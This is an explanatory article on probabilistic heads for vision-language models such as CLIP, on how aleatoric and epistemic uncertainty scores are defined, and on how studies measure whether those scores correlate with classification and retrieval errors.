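# Whether epistemic uncertainty from probabilistic heads tracks the errors of pretrained vision-language models

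## What are a probabilistic head, epistemic uncertainty and model error?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images paired with text. Contrastive VLMs turn an image and a piece of text into vectors of the same length, called embeddings, and place the two close together when the image and text match. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, is the standard example, and Google's SigLIP is a later relative. People use these models to label and search images, and developers also reuse their image half, the vision encoder, as the visual input stage of multimodal chat models. Those chat models depend heavily on the encoder. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 210 multimodal models from 70 vision encoders and three language models to predict which encoders work best.

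An embedding is a single point and doesn't show how far a user should trust it, so researchers have built small add-on modules, called probabilistic heads, that also supply an uncertainty score. One part of that score, epistemic uncertainty, is meant to reflect gaps in what the model has learned. The score is useful for catching mistakes only if it tends to be higher when the model is wrong. Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* that whether it does depends heavily on the method and the dataset.

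### How CLIP classifies without task training

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the training procedure, which works on batches of N pairs. An image encoder embeds each image, a text encoder embeds each text, and the cosine similarities between every image and every text form an N × N table. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, it equals their dot product.) The N true pairs lie on the diagonal, and training adjusts both encoders to raise those entries relative to the others. SigLIP differs mainly in the loss. It replaces CLIP's softmax, which scores each entry relative to the others in its row or column, with a separate yes-or-no classification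 of each pair, as *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

Nothing in this procedure involves a fixed list of classes. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each candidate class, usually "a photo of a [class]", embeds all the texts, embeds the image, and picks the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity to the image. This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model has had no training on that particular task. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. In the form given in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026), with v(x) for the image embedding and t(c) for the text embedding of class c:

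$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v(x), t(c))/\tau)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\cos(v(x), t(c'))/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ is a number that CLIP learns during training. In the released code, OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model multiplies the cosines by 100, which amounts to τ = 0.01. Here is an invented example for a photograph of a grey, dog-like animal:

| Text | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Softmax probability |
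|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 0.879 |
| a photo of a wolf | 0.25 | 25 | 0.119 |
| a photo of a cat | 0.21 | 21 | 0.002 |

The model predicts "dog" with a softmax confidence (the largest of the probabilities) of about 0.88. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus this confidence, about 0.12, which doesn't require a probabilistic head.

The cosines in the table may look low for a confident answer, but they are of a realistic size. For construction-safety texts and generated images, *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) reports an average of 0.178 across 22,200 mismatched pairs. Curators who used CLIP to filter web data for the LAION-400M dataset kept pairs above 0.3, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). Everything of interest therefore happens in a narrow band, and the factor of 100 magnifies it. In the first example in OpenAI's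 documentation, "a diagram" gets 0.993 against "a dog" and "a cat", and working backwards from those probabilities, the winning cosine is ahead by only about 0.055. (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, print the softmax without a temperature. Taken literally, their formula would give "dog" 0.34 in the table above, barely more than one third.)

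One weakness of softmax confidence is that it depends only on the differences between the cosines. If all three cosines in the table fell by 0.10, to 0.17, 0.15 and 0.11, the confidence would still be 0.88, although the image would now match "dog" no better than an unrelated picture might. Confidence also depends on the list of candidates. If the image shows a fox and "fox" is not on the list, the probabilities of dog, wolf and cat still add up to 1. Lin and colleagues illustrate a more ordinary failure, in which an image from a class they label "Alaskan" lies close to the text embedding for "Husky" and so receives high confidence in the wrong label.

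### What a probabilistic head adds

A probabilistic head replaces the single point with a probability distribution over embeddings. A simple version outputs a mean vector, which gives the position of the embedding, and a variance for each coordinate, which describes the width of the distribution in that direction. Two photographs can then have the same mean but very different widths.

*ProbVLM* (Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues, 2023) adds such a head to a frozen encoder, one whose weights stay fixed. The existing embedding serves as an estimate of the mean, and the head learns the remaining parameters. This avoids repeating the original training, which few groups have the resources to do. If the system still classifies with the original embedding, the head changes none of its predictions. It only adds an ordering of them from more to less trustworthy, and the question is whether that ordering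 is accurate.

Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*, instead trained a probabilistic model from scratch, but their reason for using distributions rather than points applies to both designs. Matching between images and texts is many-to-many. The captions "a train", "train station" and "train parked next to a station" can all correctly describe one picture, and "a train" fits every train picture in the collection. Contrastive training treats only one pairing as right and pushes the others apart, so the caption ends up at an intermediate distance from images it describes correctly. A wide distribution can cover all of them. In their model, shorter texts tended to have higher uncertainty, and cutting the background out of one train picture raised its uncertainty value from 0.109 to 0.117.

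### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The width in the train example reflects ambiguity in the input. Uncertainty that comes from ambiguity or noise is called aleatoric, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought the distinction into wide use for image models. A thought experiment in *JUCAL* (2026) helps to separate the two by considering an observer who knows exactly how likely each label is for a given input. This observer has no epistemic uncertainty, so any remaining uncertainty about the label is aleatoric.

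A photograph of an animal so distant that it covers only a few pixels produces aleatoric uncertainty. The pixels could show a dog or a wolf, and training on another million animal pictures would not change that. A better camera would, but only by changing the input. When Kendall and Gal trained a network to label each pixel of street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty rose at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera.

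A clear satellite image of farmland can illustrate epistemic uncertainty. *ViLU* (2025), a study of failure prediction, reports that CLIP correctly classifies only 35.8% of the images in EuroSAT, a satellite dataset with ten land types. Someone used to such images could read many of them, and a model trained on more of them should improve. Kendall and Gal show a similar failure in a street scene, where their network missed a footpath. Epistemic uncertainty was high there, but aleatoric uncertainty was not. They argue that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data, which is the main reason to hope that an epistemic score will catch errors. They also observe that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty, so a model trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs may have little left on everyday photographs.

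The formal definition starts from the network's weights, written θ. Training produces one setting of the weights, but many other settings would fit the training data D about as well. Bayesian statistics describes them with a posterior distribution p(θ | D), which gives each setting a probability in light of the data. Ju and colleagues define the epistemic uncertainty of an encoder f for an input x as the trace of the covariance of its embedding z = f(x; θ) over that posterior:

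$$U_{\text{ep}}(x) = \operatorname{Tr}\big(\operatorname{Cov}_{p(\theta \mid D)}(z)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid D)}\big[\lVert f(x;\theta) - \bar z \rVert^2\big]$$

Here z̄ is the average embedding over the posterior, and the trace adds up the variances of all the coordinates. This sum measures how far the embeddings of the same image scatter around their average across all plausible versions of the encoder.

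Suppose only two settings are plausible, each with probability 1/2, and embeddings have two coordinates. If both settings map a familiar image to (1, 0), the uncertainty is 0. If they map an unfamiliar image to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the average is (0.8, 0.4), each embedding is at a squared distance of 0.2 from it, and the uncertainty is 0.2. For embeddings of length 1, the formula reduces to 1 − ‖z̄‖², so the uncertainty lies between 0, when the embeddings all agree, and 1, when they are so scattered that they cancel out.

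Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a network the size of CLIP, because the posterior has no closed form and OpenAI released each CLIP model with only one set of weights. Every practical score is therefore an approximation. Upadhyay and colleagues, for instance, vary only the weights of the small head, although the definition also covers those of the encoder.

Researchers also disagree about the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the term has been used for quantities based on density, information and variance, which need not agree. They also object to treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy. The formula above supports their objection because it doesn't include the correct label. If all plausible encoders placed an image at the same wrong point, the uncertainty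 would be 0 but the answer would be wrong. The encoders could also place an image at widely scattered points that are all nearest to the text "dog", which would give high uncertainty even though the answer never changed. Any link between uncertainty and error therefore depends on how models and data behave in practice, and only measurement can establish it.

### Error, and the sign of the correlation

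In classification, an error is a prediction whose top class is not the true class. If the animal in the table above was a wolf, the prediction "dog" is an error, even though "wolf" came a close second.

In retrieval, the user supplies a caption and the model ranks a collection of images by similarity to it, or the user supplies an image and the model ranks captions. The model makes an error when it doesn't rank the right item first. This measure is noisier than the one for classification because datasets label only some of the right answers. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that COCO Caption, a common retrieval benchmark, labels more than 80% of its true matches as negatives. A search for "a train is next to a train station" can return a matching picture and still count as an error. Such errors should be most common for vague captions that fit many images, so a score that only measures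 ambiguity can look like a good detector of retrieval errors.

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty score is below a chosen threshold. A lower threshold leaves fewer answers, which should be more accurate if the score tracks the model's errors.

Whether they are more accurate depends on the correlation between uncertainty and error. Suppose a model labels ten images, seven correctly and three wrongly, and the user withholds the three predictions with the highest uncertainty:

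| Correlation of uncertainty with error | Errors among the three withheld | Accuracy of the seven that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (perfect separation) | 3 | 100% |
| Zero | 0.9 on average | 70% on average |
| Negative (fully reversed) | 0 | 57% |

If uncertainty correlates positively with error, withholding the most uncertain answers makes the remaining ones more accurate. If the correlation is zero, withholding is no better than discarding answers at random, so the system answers less often but the answers it gives are wrong just as often. A negative correlation is worse than having no score, because the answers that pass the threshold are the less reliable ones, and a user who trusts the score will rely on them most.

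The sign of a good correlation also depends on which quantities a study compares. Ju and colleagues correlate the fraction of predictions rejected with the accuracy of those that remain, so a positive value is good. A negative value would be good in a study that correlates uncertainty directly with accuracy.

Users can reverse an uncertainty score whose correlation is negative, but this helps only if the correlation is consistently negative across datasets. One of the baselines that Ju and colleagues tested, a Gaussian mixture model, treats an image as uncertain when its embedding falls where few training examples lie. Fitted to pairs from the web dataset LAION-2B, it had an average correlation of 0.983 on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects, and −0.908 on Food101, a set of dishes. Someone with a new collection of unlabelled images could not tell whether to reverse the score.

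## How do probabilistic heads turn an embedding into an uncertainty score?

A short formula reduces the distribution from a probabilistic head to a single uncertainty score. Some methods predict a width for each input, while others vary a network's weights and measure how much its output changes. An epistemic score should shrink with more training data of the same kind, so testing for this is a useful check on any score.

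### ProbVLM: the network and its losses

ProbVLM (Upadhyay et al.) adds a small network, or head, to the image encoder and another to the text encoder. Each head is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers. The first of its three layers maps the embedding to 256 numbers, the second keeps that size, and the third returns to the embedding's original length. Training adjusts only these two heads.

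Take an image whose frozen embedding is z. For each coordinate of z, the head outputs a reconstruction ẑ, a scale α̂ and a shape β̂. Together they define a generalised Gaussian distribution with the density

$$p(z) = \frac{\hat\beta}{2\hat\alpha\,\Gamma(1/\hat\beta)} \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{|\hat z - z|}{\hat\alpha}\right)^{\hat\beta}\right)$$

where Γ is the gamma function, a smooth extension of the factorial. The scale sets the width of the distribution and the shape sets the weight of its tails. A shape of 2 gives an ordinary Gaussian, and a shape of 1 gives the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Upadhyay and colleagues chose this family because reconstruction errors can have heavy tails.

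The first loss trains the head to reproduce the embedding it received. It is the negative logarithm of the density, without a constant:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \left(\frac{|\hat z - z|}{\hat\alpha}\right)^{\hat\beta} - \log\frac{\hat\beta}{\hat\alpha} + \log\Gamma\!\left(\frac{1}{\hat\beta}\right)$$

A larger scale reduces the first term and increases the second. For a reconstruction error of size r and a fixed shape β̂, the loss is lowest at α̂ = β̂^(1/β̂) · r, which equals r when the shape is 1. In that case, if the smallest error the head can achieve on a coordinate is 0.02, the best scale is also 0.02. The head predicts the scale from the embedding alone, so it learns the typical error size for similar embeddings.

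On its own, this loss would reveal little about ambiguity, because the target is the same vector as the input. A head that passes a 512-dimensional embedding through 256 units makes errors mainly because it has to compress. The second loss therefore compares each reconstruction with the frozen embedding of the other half of the pair. With V for the image and T for its caption:

$$L_{\text{cross}} = \left(\frac{|\hat z_V - z_T|}{\hat\alpha_V}\right)^{\hat\beta_V} - \log\frac{\hat\beta_V}{\hat\alpha_V} + \log\Gamma\!\left(\frac{1}{\hat\beta_V}\right) + \left(\frac{|\hat z_T - z_V|}{\hat\alpha_T}\right)^{\hat\beta_T} - \log\frac{\hat\beta_T}{\hat\alpha_T} + \log\Gamma\!\left(\frac{1}{\hat\beta_T}\right)$$

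The loss is lower when the image's distribution gives a high density to the caption's embedding and the caption's distribution gives a high density to the image's embedding. If similar images have captions scattered over a wide region, no single reconstruction is close to all of them, so a wider distribution lowers the loss. Upadhyay and colleagues derived this loss from the probability that a draw from the image's distribution coincides with a draw from the caption's. The exact expression was too unwieldy for training, so they replaced one of the two distributions with a spike at the frozen embedding.

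The full loss adds the pieces together:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}}^{V} + L_{\text{rec}}^{T} + \lambda_{\text{cross}} L_{\text{cross}}$$

In a test with BLIP, another vision-language model, on the COCO captions, the uncertainties were meaningful only when the weight λ_cross was above zero, but a large weight interfered with the reconstruction.

The learned width can also reflect faults in the encoder. If CLIP places some type of image far from its captions, the cross-modal errors for those images are large, and the head learns to predict a wide distribution. This uncertainty is aleatoric with respect to the head, since further training of the head would not remove it, but partly epistemic with respect to the encoder, since a better encoder might. The formula cannot separate the two. The effect is limited to types of image that occur in the head's own training data.

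### ProbVLM's two variances

The aleatoric score is the variance of the generalised Gaussian:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{\hat\alpha^2\,\Gamma(3/\hat\beta)}{\Gamma(1/\hat\beta)}$$

This gives α̂²/2 for a shape parameter of 2 and 2α̂² for a shape parameter of 1. Computing it takes one pass through the head.

The epistemic score comes from dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Developers normally use it only during training, to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on afterwards and runs the same input several times. Each pass then uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the outputs stands in for the spread over plausible weights. Upadhyay and colleagues train their heads with a dropout probability of 0.1 and compute, over M passes,

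$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\hat z_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat z_j\right)^2$$

As an invented example, suppose the head predicts a scale of 0.02 and a shape of 1 for one coordinate, and four passes reconstruct that coordinate as 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11. The aleatoric variance is 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. The reconstructions average 0.10, and their variance is 0.00005. ProbVLM's total uncertainty is the sum, 0.00085, and almost all of it is aleatoric. In such a case, ranking images by the total is in effect ranking them by the predicted aleatoric variance. Averaging the total over the coordinates gives one number per image, which Upadhyay and colleagues used to choose images for further training.

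ProbVLM applies dropout only in the head, so the encoder runs once and every dropout pass starts from the same z. The epistemic score therefore measures the head's uncertainty about reconstructing z, while the encoder's weights stay fixed. The operation counts that Ju and colleagues report are consistent with this design. In their tests, one pass through the CLIP encoder takes 9.25 billion operations and one pass through the head takes 0.11 billion, so ten dropout passes with ProbVLM take 9.25 + 10 × 0.11 = 10.35 billion. However, their discussion of results groups ProbVLM with methods that "perturb the backbone", meaning the encoder. Both their operation counts and ProbVLM's design contradict that description.

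A more basic limit is that the trained head's only information about an image is its embedding z. If CLIP maps a photograph of a wolf to the same point as a photograph of a dog, the head returns the same distribution for both, whatever its dropout rate. It can give a high uncertainty score to regions of the embedding space where errors are common, but it cannot detect that a particular image has been mapped to the wrong place.

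### PCME++ and ProLIP: widths learned with the encoder

PCME++ and ProLIP learn distributions while training the vision-language model itself, so they do not separate the encoder from the head. Both represent an input as a Gaussian with a mean vector μ and a diagonal covariance matrix Σ, which contains a separate variance for each coordinate.

PCME++ estimates the variances with an extra self-attention block, a component that combines information from different parts of the input. Chun and colleagues describe its training objective in their account of ProLIP. It starts from the expected squared distance between a draw from each distribution:

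$$d(Z_1, Z_2) = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)$$

The model converts this distance, d, into the log-odds that the two inputs match, −a·d + b, where a and b are learned. Training compares the result with the dataset's yes-or-no label. Because a larger variance increases an input's distance from every other input, training lowers the variances of pairs labelled as matches and raises those of pairs that are close together but labelled as mismatches. A vague caption fits many pictures, but the dataset labels most of them as mismatches, so the caption ends up with a large variance.

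This loss worked poorly at large scale. Chun and colleagues found that it soon reached a small value at which its gradient almost vanished, so training became slow or unstable, and they put PCME++'s zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet at 34%. ProLIP replaces the loss with a version of SigLIP's, in which the log-odds of a match between image v and text t are

$$a\left(\mu_v^{\top}\mu_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_t)\right) - b$$

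The first term in the brackets is the familiar cosine similarity, and the second subtracts a penalty for width.

ProLIP also omits the extra block. Both of its encoders are transformers, which process an input as a sequence of tokens (image patches or pieces of words). CLIP-style models take the embedding from one special token, and ProLIP adds a second, the uncertainty token. A final linear layer converts this token's output into the logarithm of the variance for each coordinate of the embedding. The layer is initialized so that these values start at about −10, which gives each coordinate an initial variance of about 0.00005 and keeps early training stable.

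Some patterns in ProLIP's uncertainties come directly from its training. Chun and colleagues noticed that the matching loss alone often produced distribution widths that people found counterintuitive, so they added an inclusion loss. It pushes the distribution of a text to cover that of its image, and the distribution of an input with 75% of its tokens masked to cover that of the complete input. ProLIP's higher uncertainty for short captions and for pictures without a background is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to represent ambiguity by itself, because training rewarded wider distributions for inputs with less information.

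Both scores measure aleatoric uncertainty, the term Chun and colleagues use for ProLIP. A single fixed set of weights predicts the variance, and neither method measures how much the prediction would change under other plausible weights.

Comparisons on frozen models often list PCME++ as a baseline, but they use a refitted version. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler, 2025), for example, uses a small ProbVLM-style network that keeps the frozen embedding as the mean and learns only the variances, using PCME++'s loss. Its learning rate was 10⁻⁸, the smallest value in the search, compared with 10⁻⁴ for ProbVLM. The baseline's results are therefore weak evidence about PCME++ as its developer trained it.

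### AsymVLM: concentration on the sphere

CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, so they all lie on the surface of a sphere. The Gaussian-type distributions of ProbVLM and PCME++ spread into the space around it, where no real embedding can be. Ju, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the Asymmetric Uncertainty Structure of Pre-trained VLMs on the Unit Hypersphere*, instead use distributions that exist only on the surface. One option is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, whose density at a unit vector x is

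$$p(x; \mu, \kappa) = C_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\,\mu^{\top}x)$$

Here μ is the central direction, κ is the concentration and C_d(κ) makes the total probability 1 in d dimensions. A low κ means high uncertainty. The density at the centre is about 2.7 times the density at a point whose cosine with the centre is 0.9 when κ = 10, and about 22,000 times when κ = 100. The other option, the power spherical distribution, has the same two parameters, but its normalising constant is easier to compute.

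AsymVLM trains a head on the text encoder only. The head outputs μ and κ for each caption, and a CLIP-style loss raises the log-density of the matching image's embedding relative to the others in the batch. The score for a text and an image is κ times their cosine similarity, plus a term that depends only on κ. In effect, AsymVLM learns a scaling factor for each text, whereas CLIP multiplies every cosine by the same factor of about 100.

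The images keep their ordinary point embeddings. Ju and colleagues (2025) justify this by noting that the word "dog" applies to many animals, while a photograph shows one particular dog. They argue that texts therefore have high aleatoric uncertainty and images have little, so any uncertainty about an image is mostly epistemic and should be addressed with broader training data. Their formal argument assumes that the object can always be identified from its image, which is false for a blurred picture or an animal a few pixels wide.

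AsymVLM computes an aleatoric uncertainty score from the text alone. The score is useful for caption queries in retrieval, but it cannot rank images by trustworthiness in zero-shot classification, because the text "a photo of a dog" has the same concentration κ for every image.

AsymVLM also adjusts the direction of the text embedding, so it can change which image ranks first, unlike a head that only adds variances. ProbVLM can also change the top image if a system searches with its reconstruction ẑ instead of the original embedding z. In retrieval tests by Ju and colleagues (2025), ProbVLM consistently had lower recall than the unmodified model, while AsymVLM had higher recall.

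### GroVE: a map from a small hidden space

Venkataramanan and colleagues' method, GroVE, uses Gaussian processes instead of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Given some known points, it predicts the function's value elsewhere, along with a variance that grows with distance from those points.

GroVE assumes that each image-text pair comes from one point in a hidden space of five or ten dimensions, depending on the dataset. One Gaussian process maps the hidden point to the image embedding and another maps it to the text embedding. Training finds the hidden points together with the two maps, which makes the method a Gaussian process latent variable model. The loss has one part for reconstructing the frozen embeddings and another for making the predicted image and text distributions of a pair agree. The computation for a full Gaussian process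 grows with the cube of the number of examples, so GroVE summarises the training data with 250 representative points.

For a new image, GroVE starts from a random hidden point and moves it until the embedding predicted from that point fits the image's frozen embedding. The image's Gaussian process then gives a variance for each coordinate at that point, and the uncertainty score is the average of these variances. Venkataramanan and colleagues acknowledge that this search requires more computation than neural-network heads do.

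The GroVE paper describes the score as combining uncertainty about the hidden point with noise in the model's predictions, and it presents the method mainly as a way to model ambiguous inputs. An ambiguous embedding fits several hidden points about equally well, which is an aleatoric effect. However, the variance of the Gaussian process itself shrinks when training examples fall near the hidden point, so it is epistemic, at least with respect to the map from the hidden space to the embeddings. The score is therefore best classified as mixed.

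Venkataramanan and colleagues also found that GroVE's uncertainty rose steadily as they masked more of the images and texts. This result cannot show which type of uncertainty dominates, because masking makes an image both more ambiguous and less like the training data.

### Monte Carlo dropout in the encoder

Dropout can also go into the encoder. The user embeds the same image several times, switching off random units inside CLIP on each pass, and takes the variance of the embeddings as the score. Ju and colleagues (2026) use ten passes. This needs no head or additional training data, but the ten passes take 92.5 billion operations per image, compared with 9.25 billion for an ordinary prediction.

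This score is the closest in form to the formal definition of epistemic uncertainty because it varies the encoder itself. It also avoids the limit on heads that receive only the finished embedding. If a wolf and a dog have the same z in the normal encoder, their embeddings can still scatter by different amounts when units drop out, because the two images produce different activations in earlier layers.

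The weak point of this method is that the thinned networks may not be plausible alternatives. The Bayesian interpretation of dropout assumes that the network was also trained with dropout, so that it learned to work with units missing. If an encoder was trained without it, the variance measures how sensitive the embedding is to a kind of damage that the encoder never encountered, and the size of the variance depends on a dropout rate that the user picks. The variance is still meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but the approximation is much looser than for an encoder trained with dropout.

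### BayesVLM: plausible weights in the last layer

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates the posterior over the weights more directly. Its method, BayesVLM, trains no new module and instead uses the linear layer at the end of each CLIP encoder. For an image x, the main part of the encoder produces a feature vector φ(x), which a matrix P projects to the embedding g = Pφ(x). A matrix Q projects text features in the same way. BayesVLM treats only P and Q as uncertain and keeps the rest of both encoders fixed, because a posterior over all their weights would be too large to compute.

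The posterior comes from a Laplace approximation, which replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The curvature of the training loss at those weights sets the Gaussian's width. A weight has a small variance if changing it slightly raises the loss sharply, and a large variance if the loss hardly changes, because many values are then plausible.

CLIP's loss complicates this step because it compares every pair with all the others in the batch, whereas the standard Bayesian formula assumes independent examples. Baumann and colleagues handle it by modelling images given the texts and texts given the images as two separate problems. They also factor the huge curvature matrix into two smaller ones, which they estimate from about 327,000 image-text pairs from LAION-400M. The embedding of an image then has the distribution

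$$g \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(P\varphi(x),\; \left(\varphi(x)^{\top}\tilde A^{-1}\varphi(x)\right)\tilde B^{-1}\right)$$

in which P now stands for the trained matrix. The matrix Ã summarises the feature vectors of the training images, and B̃ summarises how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the embedding. Both also include a term from the prior, which corresponds to the penalty on large weights in CLIP's training.

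Only φ(x)ᵀÃ⁻¹φ(x) differs between images. Suppose feature vectors have two coordinates and most training images have features mainly along the first, so that Ã is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. An image with features (1, 0) then gets 1/100 = 0.01, and an image with features (0, 1) gets 1. More training images of the second kind would increase the second diagonal entry and reduce the uncertainty for (0, 1).

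BayesVLM next carries the variances through to the cosine similarity. For each image-text pair, it calculates an approximate mean m and variance s² of the cosine from the two embedding distributions. It then shrinks the scaled cosine before the softmax:

$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{t\,m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}t^2 s^2}}$$

where t is CLIP's multiplier. Take the earlier example with cosines of 0.27 for "dog", 0.25 for "wolf" and 0.21 for "cat", and a multiplier of 100. If each cosine has a standard deviation of 0.01, the confidence in "dog" drops from 0.88 to 0.84. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it drops to 0.69.

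The three standard deviations are equal in this example, so "dog" remains the top prediction. When they differ between classes, the adjustment can change the prediction. Baumann and colleagues report only small changes in accuracy on most datasets, but accuracy on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, rose from 59.82% to 61.43%.

### Is BayesVLM's uncertainty aleatoric?

Ju and colleagues (2026) classify BayesVLM as a method for aleatoric uncertainty only. Their own definition, the trace of the embedding's covariance over plausible weights, leads to a different answer. For BayesVLM, before the embedding is scaled to length 1, this trace equals

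$$\operatorname{Tr}(\operatorname{Cov}(g)) = \left(\varphi(x)^{\top}\tilde A^{-1}\varphi(x)\right)\operatorname{Tr}(\tilde B^{-1})$$

This score applies Ju and colleagues' definition to a posterior that covers only the last layer. They approximate their general formula by assuming that the embedding changes linearly with the weights. That assumption holds exactly in BayesVLM, because its only uncertain weights multiply the features directly. Training on more examples with similar features also lowers the score, as it should for a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

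Baumann and colleagues' use of BayesVLM to choose images for further training supports the same reading. They choose images with BALD, which measures how much an image's label would reveal about the model's weights. BALD would be zero for every image if the weights had no spread, so it depends on epistemic uncertainty. Selection by BALD, or by a related measure called EPIG, generally led to better models than selection at random or by predictive entropy, although on two of the target domains the accuracy was similar to that of an entropy method that also picked training images close to the test data. They also showed that the variance of the cosine grew as they covered more of an image with grey squares. This result is less informative because it was a single example and covering an image also makes it more ambiguous.

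There are reasonable grounds for hesitating over the epistemic label. BayesVLM leaves out almost all the weights of the encoder, so it misses any ignorance in the earlier layers. If those layers give a wolf the same features as a dog, the two images get the same score. Baumann and colleagues also tuned the strength of the data's influence on the posterior, using labelled ImageNet images, so the absolute size of the variance is partly a calibration choice. And Ju and colleagues (2025) left BayesVLM out of their AsymVLM comparison because it passes its uncertainty on to the cosine similarities and does not provide a single number for each embedding. (The trace above would supply one.)

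These objections concern how completely BayesVLM measures epistemic uncertainty, and none of them makes its embedding variance aleatoric. The final class probabilities, however, are "mixed". Their entropy is high when the weights are uncertain, but also when an image lies between "dog" and "wolf" under every plausible setting of the weights. A study that uses this entropy as BayesVLM's score therefore tests epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together.

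Ju and colleagues (2026) excluded the methods they had labeled aleatoric only, including BayesVLM and GroVE, from their experiments. Among existing uncertainty methods for frozen vision-language models, they compared their own proposal only with ProbVLM and encoder dropout. Their results therefore do not show how a Laplace posterior would have ranked the same predictions.

The table gives the kind of uncertainty that follows from each mechanism, next to the label that Ju and colleagues (2026) assign.

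| Method | Encoder | Score | Kind of uncertainty | Label in Ju and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbVLM, predicted width | Frozen | Variance of a generalised Gaussian | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
| ProbVLM, dropout | Frozen | Spread of the head's reconstructions | Epistemic, for the head only | Epistemic |
| PCME++ | Trained with the method | Predicted Gaussian variance | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
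| ProLIP | Trained with the method | Variance from the uncertainty token | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
| AsymVLM | Frozen | Concentration κ, for texts only | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
| GroVE | Frozen | Average Gaussian process variance | Mixed | Aleatoric |
| BayesVLM, embedding | Last layer uncertain, rest fixed | Covariance over plausible last-layer weights | Epistemic, for the last layer only | Aleatoric |
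| BayesVLM, class probabilities | Last layer uncertain, rest fixed | Entropy or confidence after the adjusted softmax | Mixed | No separate label |
| Monte Carlo dropout in the encoder | Units switched off at random | Spread of the embeddings | Epistemic, loosely approximated | Epistemic |

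## How is the correlation between uncertainty and error measured?

Variance and entropy have different units, so studies usually ignore the size of an uncertainty score and assess how it ranks predictions. Upadhyay and colleagues compare groups of queries, Ju and colleagues (2026) compare rejection levels, and Lin and colleagues compare single predictions. A score can get a perfect result on either of the first two, coarser comparisons and still be poor at distinguishing wrong predictions from right ones.

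### Groups of queries

In retrieval, Recall@k is the share of queries for which a right item appears among the first k results. Upadhyay and colleagues sort the queries into uncertainty levels, from most to least certain, and calculate Recall@k for each level. They then compute Spearman's S, which compares the ranks of two quantities. For n levels without ties,

$$S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

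where d is the difference between a level's rank in uncertainty and its rank in recall. With a good score, recall falls from each level to the next, so the ideal value is −1.

They also fit a straight line to Recall@1 across the levels and report

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_\ell (r_\ell - \hat r_\ell)^2}{\sum_\ell (r_\ell - \bar r)^2}$$

where r is the recall at a level, r̂ is the value on the line and r̄ is the average. R² is 1 when all the points lie exactly on the line. It is the same for a rising line and a falling one, so Upadhyay and colleagues combine the two measures into −SR², which has an ideal value of 1. As an invented example, if five levels have a recall of 60%, 50%, 45%, 48% and 30%, then S = −0.9, R² = 0.82 and −SR² = 0.73.

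None of these numbers depends on how much recall falls. If recall drops in equal steps, −SR² is a perfect 1 whether the drop is from 60.4% to 60.0% or from 90% to 10%.

The small number of levels is another weakness. The S values that Upadhyay and colleagues print for CLIP move in steps of 0.1, apart from small rounding differences. Five levels would produce these steps, because the formula becomes 1 − Σd²/20 and Σd² is always even. The number five is an inference, and their values for BLIP don't follow the same steps. With five levels, 14 of the 120 possible orders give an S of −0.7 or lower, so an uncertainty score unrelated to error would produce such a value about 12% of the time.

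### Rejection levels

Ju and colleagues start with all predictions and reject the most uncertain ones in stages, up to 90%. At each stage they calculate the accuracy of the predictions that remain:

$$A(q) = \frac{\text{correct predictions among those retained}}{\text{number of predictions retained}}$$

The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy, A(q), against the fraction rejected, q. S is Spearman's correlation between A(q) and q, and its ideal value is +1.

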